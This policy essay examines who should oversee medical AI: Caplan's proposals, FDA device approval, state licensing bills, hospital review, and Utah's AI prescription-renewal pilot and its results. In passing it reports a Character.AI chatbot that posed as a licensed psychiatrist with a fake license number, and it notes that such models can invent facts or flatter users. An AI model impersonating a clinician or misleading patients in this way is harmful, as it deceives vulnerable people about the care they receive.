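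Caplan wants answers from lawmakers on disclosure, competence, liability and privacy, but in these statements he has not proposed what the answers should be. His most specific requests are to the profession. The American Medical Association has instead looked to government. It asked the FDA in August 2026 for risk-based oversight of generative AI, and it has also recommended four ways for Congress to make mental health chatbots safer, according to the AMA's *5 prompts to help patients get the most out of AI chatbots*. If the largest doctors' association thinks regulators and lawmakers should set the rules, Caplan may not find enough medical societies willing to go first, as his plan requires.

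Elsewhere in the interview, Caplan predicted "faster approvals with more real-world post-approval monitoring" in medical research generally. He said seriously ill patients now care more about getting into trials than about being protected from research. He did not recommend faster approvals or apply the prediction to AI, so it is not evidence that he supports releasing chatbots first and checking them later.

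### No recorded position on the FDA

Caplan has no recorded position on what the FDA should do about AI. He gives the agency no specific role in his commentaries on chatbots or in the 2026 interview. He comes closest in *The Wellness Industry*, a 2024 commentary on products such as probiotic face creams and magnetic-pulse machines. There he called the FDA "just too overwhelmed" with drugs, devices and vaccines to give wellness products much attention, and said it should get more money to regulate them. He also wanted the Federal Trade Commission to pursue advertisements that promise health benefits.

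None of that concerned AI. Someone who thinks the FDA is overwhelmed could support giving it more money to oversee AI as well, or giving that job to somebody else. Caplan has not said which he favors.

### Can doctors do the checking?

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, has criticized the kind of rule that Caplan gave doctors in 2025. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes his argument that current oversight relies too heavily on a "human in the loop", a clinician who reviews each AI recommendation before acting on it. Price contends that most clinicians have neither the expertise nor the time to do this well. Researchers have found that clinicians often miss flawed or biased models even with tools meant to expose the problem. Teaching more about AI in medical schools should help with the knowledge gap, but Price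 expects automation bias to persist, especially under pressure. Hospitals could test the systems themselves, but smaller and poorer ones lack the staff and end up passing the work back to clinicians.

One of Price's examples shows why even a careful doctor can miss a flaw in an algorithm. An algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays worked well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor who sees one X-ray at a time has almost no chance of discovering this.

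In *Ask Your Doctor. What Doctor?*, published on December 4, 2026, Caplan argued that telling viewers of drug advertisements to consult their doctor is a safeguard that protects very few of them. Nearly a third of Americans have no doctor, the average wait for a specialist is 31 days, and visits leave little time to talk. The essay does not mention chatbots, but the same lack of time would affect a doctor who is supposed to check an AI's reasoning between patients, and someone who consults a chatbot at home may have no doctor to ask.

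Caplan's own 2023 demand is the best reply to Price. If a professional society had vetted the pneumonia algorithm on X-rays from several hospitals, it would probably have found the flaw before any doctor relied on the results. It could also have reported how the algorithm performed for different groups of patients. That information is often missing. The racial makeup of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. The doctor would then only have to notice when a patient falls outside the conditions in which the tool works, or when its advice does not fit the examination findings. Price's short-term proposal is similar. Where clinicians stay in the loop, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give them clear, limited roles, with training and continued monitoring.

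This reply works only if the vetting exists, and the doctors Caplan advised in 2025 mostly lacked it. The reply would also require him to soften his advice on liability. It is fair to hold a doctor responsible for ignoring a tool's published limits, but much harder to justify blaming the doctor for a hidden flaw that only a study across several hospitals could reveal. A society's approval might also make automation bias worse, since doctors may check a tool less carefully once experts have endorsed it.

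Caplan and Price disagree about the doctor's role in the longer run. Price wants developers and regulators to test AI systems for use with minimal supervision, and experts to audit random samples of the systems' work afterwards, so that places with few doctors could use them safely. Caplan wrote in 2025 that the final word is "still a doctor's job". He has not ruled out Price's arrangement, since he expected in 2023 that AI would guide some patients' care. Whether he would accept it depends on when he would consider a system competent enough to take on a task. He has raised that question but has not yet proposed a test for it.

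## Where others disagree on who should approve medical AI and when

Caplan began criticizing medical chatbots in 2023, the year the US government started writing general rules for AI. That October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The order focused on catastrophic dangers, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons or evades human control, but it also directed HHS to set up a program to track clinical errors caused by AI. President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, and signed a replacement three days later. Bortolotto and Stevens, in *Medical AI*, object that the new administration dropped policies against harmful bias to speed up innovation.

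Caplan's commentaries on chatbots are about harm to individual patients, and he takes no position in them on catastrophic risk. The two concerns call for different checks, because a model far too weak to help with a weapon can still give dangerous advice to someone who is suicidal. The order's reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, roughly 300 times the number used to train GPT-3, so it would not have covered the model that Koko used.

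In 2024, three FDA officials, including Robert Califf, then the commissioner, set out ideas for adapting the agency's methods to AI (Warraich, Tazbaz and Califf, in *FDA perspective on the regulation of artificial intelligence in health care*). In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in December 2023, Laura Stark, a historian at Vanderbilt University, had compared the voluntary safety commitments that seven AI companies made that July to an earlier bid for self-rule. Before Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, Henry Beecher, often considered a founder of American bioethics, had argued that scientists should judge the ethics of their own work. Beecher lost, and the regulations that followed brought in IRBs. Caplan's position is between Beecher's and the government's. He trusts professionals to set standards, but he does not want people to judge their own products or experiments.

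### Approval as a medical device

Stephen Gilbert and colleagues argued in a 2023 *Nature Medicine* article that large language model chatbots require approval as medical devices. Device approval is attractive because, before patients are exposed to a product, the company must prove its case to an agency that can reject the product, whereas a professional society can only advise against it.

Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, argues that the FDA needs no new law to regulate medical AI. In *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026), he says the agency is giving companies "carte blanche" although Congress has clearly given it authority. Some developers reply that their software practices medicine, so regulating it is up to the states. Robertson calls the choice between medical practice and device "fallacious", because a product can do a doctor's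 work and still be a device. Daniel Aaron of the University of Utah adds that the exceptions Congress wrote for software do not cover autonomous AI.

The legal argument is strong for software that makes treatment decisions by itself but weaker for a general-purpose chatbot whose developer disclaims any medical use. In either case, the FDA's authority protects people only if the agency uses it, and the agency declined to tell Payne whether it regulates "doctor" chatbots.

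### Licensing AI like a clinician

States can already act against software that poses as a doctor. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI after an investigator found that a chatbot called Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake license number. Several groups now want states or a national body to offer licenses for medical AI.

In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that generative AI should be tested before it is used in practice and supervised afterwards, as clinicians are. The FDA's device framework suits a program that reads CT scans, because testers can measure it on a limited set of tasks. A generative model may interpret lab results, set doses and counsel patients, a range of work closer to a clinician's. Bressman does not think a board-style exam is enough, since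 a model can pass one and still invent facts, flatter the user or answer the same question differently the next day. He wants developers to measure those risks before deployment, under common national standards and a central authority. University of Pennsylvania researchers made a related point in STAT News (2026), where they counted more than 250 bills on clinical AI in at least 47 states.

The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill for state legislatures that also relies on licensing. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the September 25 version. A company would receive a two-year provisional license, then a full one once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically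 receive the provisional license based on its own sworn statement. Other licensing boards could not restrict reliance on the AI. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed.

The deadline addresses the problem of a regulator who stalls, and comparing AI with human clinicians is fairer than demanding perfection. But Bressman wants proof before deployment, whereas the Cicero bill would let a company treat patients for two years while it gathers the evidence.

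In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) responded to the wider push for autonomous AI with a framework under which AI would earn clinical authority "through evidence". The framework uses "licensure" to mean permission to perform a defined clinical function, not a license to practice medicine. The AMA's liability brief, released two weeks later, assigns responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for design, health systems for how they deploy a tool, and doctors for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. This is more detailed than Caplan's answer on liability, and easier on doctors than his 2025 warning that they alone are responsible. The Cicero bill would also protect doctors, since the physician whom a company names as medical director would not be automatically liable for the AI's output.

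### The case for lighter rules

Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, thinks the agency risked regulating software for being too capable. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (Gottlieb, 2025), he objected to the agency's 2022 guidance on decision support, parts of which it has since relaxed. He argued that under that guidance, building an AI tool into an electronic health record could make the whole record system a medical device. Developers had already left out useful features to avoid this. He would exempt tools that inform clinicians from premarket review if they met FDA criteria for design and validation. Once the tools were on sale, the agency would use real-world data to check that they improved decisions.

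Gottlieb cites a study in which a chatbot reasoned better than doctors, but doctors with access to it did not make significantly better decisions than those without it. He attributes this partly to the chatbot being in a separate window instead of the patient's record. He may be right, but the study did not test a built-in version. Another possible explanation is that doctors do not know when to trust the chatbot's advice, which building it into the record would not fix. Gottlieb limits his proposal to tools that leave the decision to a clinician, so it does not support letting AI prescribe alone.

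Gardner and Singer (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, go further in *Primary Care Shortages Are Driving Patients to AI*. They point out that 92 million Americans live in areas short of primary care providers, and they blame licensing laws for much of the shortage. Patients therefore turn to general-purpose AI, whose developers keep its advice vague because specific guidance could lead the FDA to regulate it as a medical device. They write that the FDA draws its line "between general and useful" rather than between safe and unsafe.

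The best argument against treating delay as harmless is that people who cannot see a doctor do not get a safer alternative when a chatbot refuses to help them. But the evidence that AI would give them good care is much weaker. Gardner and Singer rely heavily on the case of one man whose nerve condition went undiagnosed for 50 years until an AI system identified it. A single success cannot show how often the same system misleads people.

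### Review by hospitals and accreditors

Hospitals do much of the current checking of medical AI. I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School said in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* that no federal regulator ever reviews the vast majority of medical AI. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, recommended that hospitals test and monitor their AI tools, tell patients when AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent where relevant. The recommendations are voluntary so far. If the commission made them a condition of accreditation, hospitals would have little choice but to comply, because most depend on accreditation to bill Medicare and Medicaid.

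Local review has a scientific advantage because the same tool can perform differently in hospitals with different staff, training and resources. But it is expensive. People at major hospital systems told Cohen that properly vetting one complex algorithm can cost $300,000 to $500,000. Most US hospitals are small community hospitals, and many could not pay that even once. The places with the fewest specialists, which might gain the most from AI, would be the least able to adopt it. Cohen also thinks it is wasteful for hospitals to repeat the same evaluation without sharing results, and would prefer more centralized vetting.

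Caplan's professional societies could do the shared part of that work, leaving each hospital to check how a tool performs with its own patients and staff. Hospital review cannot help people who use a chatbot at home, where Cohen says the need for regulation is much clearer.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI do a doctor's job. In 2024, the legislature created an AI policy office that can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI. In January 2026, the state announced that Doctronic, a startup that offers a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors, would use AI to renew prescriptions. A patient confirms their identity and answers the chatbot's questions about their medicines and health. The software checks a pharmacy database, then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It can renew about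 190 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control but not controlled substances or injectables.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, contains the terms. Several match what Caplan asked for in 2023. Before discussing a prescription renewal, Doctronic must tell users that they are dealing with AI, how the company will use their data and where they can complain. It may not sell their data, even in anonymous form. Patients keep the right to sue. But the state agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber, which is hard to reconcile with Caplan's view that the doctor is responsible for the treatment.

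The agreement did not require a professional society to vet the software. Doctronic's application relied on its own scientists' study of 500 telehealth visits. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time, but the study did not test prescription renewals. Bressman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

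The pilot has three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the AI issues the prescription and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only random samples, which would remove human judgment from most renewals. But a state senator who sponsored the law said at the launch that the partnership reinforced the principle of ["doctor, not device"], with automation supporting human judgment, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

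#### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. On April 20, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it. They wrote that each refill requires a new assessment of doses, side effects and drug interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one can stay on the wrong treatment for years. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the board, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last visit.

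The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor still approved every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. This was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it did not address the board's main worry, which was whether the AI would be safe once doctors stopped checking renewals in advance.

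National groups sided with the board. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, had already told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without "appropriate physician oversight" put patients at risk, and Public Citizen (2026) supported the call for suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe.

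The FDA has stayed out of the dispute. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told Payne that the state waiver does not affect federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, sees a "high likelihood" that the pilot did not comply with federal law.

#### Results so far

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's data for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. So for every 100 requests, the AI recommended six or seven renewals that a doctor would not yet have approved and made about nine referrals that doctors considered unnecessary.

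State officials also say that either the first doctor or a second one agreed with the AI in 97% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The second doctor looked only at cases where the first had objected, so this review could only raise the rate above 91%. Both figures come from Doctronic's own physicians. For a separate pilot with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, a standard that neither of Doctronic's figures would meet.

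The reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot never asked about stomach pain, the doctor reading its notes would not know about the ulcer either. Access to the patient's existing medical record would reduce this problem. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require it. Slides prepared for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot, along with clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug.

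In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents about three months after the pilot's launch. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately. In August the pilot was still in its first phase. The state had started an independent evaluation and formed a working group with the board. The agreement's initial 12-month term ended in October 2026 and could be extended once, by up to a year.

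The wider program has grown. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The newer pilots extend to first prescriptions for acne, according to *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026). Officials had reassured the board in April that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions. Michelle Mello of Stanford, who is on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, had warned of this sort of "scope creep", though she considers most of the drugs on Doctronic's list low risk (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Stanford Law School).

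### Software that changes after approval

Supporters of device approval and supporters of licensing disagree about how much a single review can establish. A drug stays the same after approval, but Doctronic's founders plan to "tune the system" so that it refers fewer patients to doctors. Each such change could also let through renewals that the earlier version would have stopped. In principle, licensing handles this better because it includes continued supervision. Device approval could include it too if the FDA required new tests after important changes.

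Caplan has not said how often societies should repeat their vetting. But he wanted ethics boards to follow experiments like Koko's from start to finish, which suggests he would want more than one review.

Evaluators could settle much of this disagreement by running the same set of cases through every version of a product. If the results barely changed between updates, one thorough approval with occasional checks would be enough. Evaluators could also test whether a good score on one task predicts performance on another, as Utah assumed when it accepted a study of diagnosis as grounds for a trial of prescription refills.

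### The cost of waiting

Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that failure to take prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription. If those figures are right, delay could lead to many deaths. But he says the difficulty includes being unable to afford the drug, which faster renewals do not solve. The AI office does not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it scheduled most measurements of benefit for the later phases. Utah may therefore reduce doctors' review before it knows how much patients benefit.

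Caplan favors checking medical AI before it is used, and his June 2026 prediction of faster approvals does not change that. He has not estimated what patients lose while they wait for a professional society to act.

A randomized trial could measure both harms. Patients with expiring prescriptions would go either to the AI or through the usual process, and researchers would count missed doses, drug reactions and hospital admissions in each group. The trial would need to be large because serious reactions to routine refills are rare. It should also include people without a regular doctor, since they have the most to gain from quick access and are the least likely to have someone notice a mistake.

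### Who is competent to judge

Each group judging Doctronic lacks something Caplan asks for. Five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversee the program. Doctronic's physicians have medical knowledge but work for the company. The medical board has medical knowledge and no stake in Doctronic, but its members belong to a profession that could lose work to AI. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute attributes most of the resistance to such economic fears. He may be right about the motive in some cases, but that does not answer Smith's point about blood thinners.

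Caplan would have professional societies approve medical AI. The American College of Physicians has the expertise, and in its letter it lists the right things to test, including whether the AI misses clinically significant problems. But the College asked for independent evidence without offering to produce any.

According to the state's slides, doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. That comparison is sensible, but it cannot reveal errors that the doctors and the AI share. A better test would use simulated patients with known problems that they mention only if asked, such as a new ulcer in a person on blood thinners. The AI and practicing doctors would each interview them, and separate panels of board members, AI specialists and outside clinicians would then grade the renewals without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had made them. If the board members rejected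 safe renewals more often than the outside clinicians did, that would lend some support to Meier's suspicion. The board would have been right to insist on a medical review before launch if the AI specialists passed dangerous renewals.
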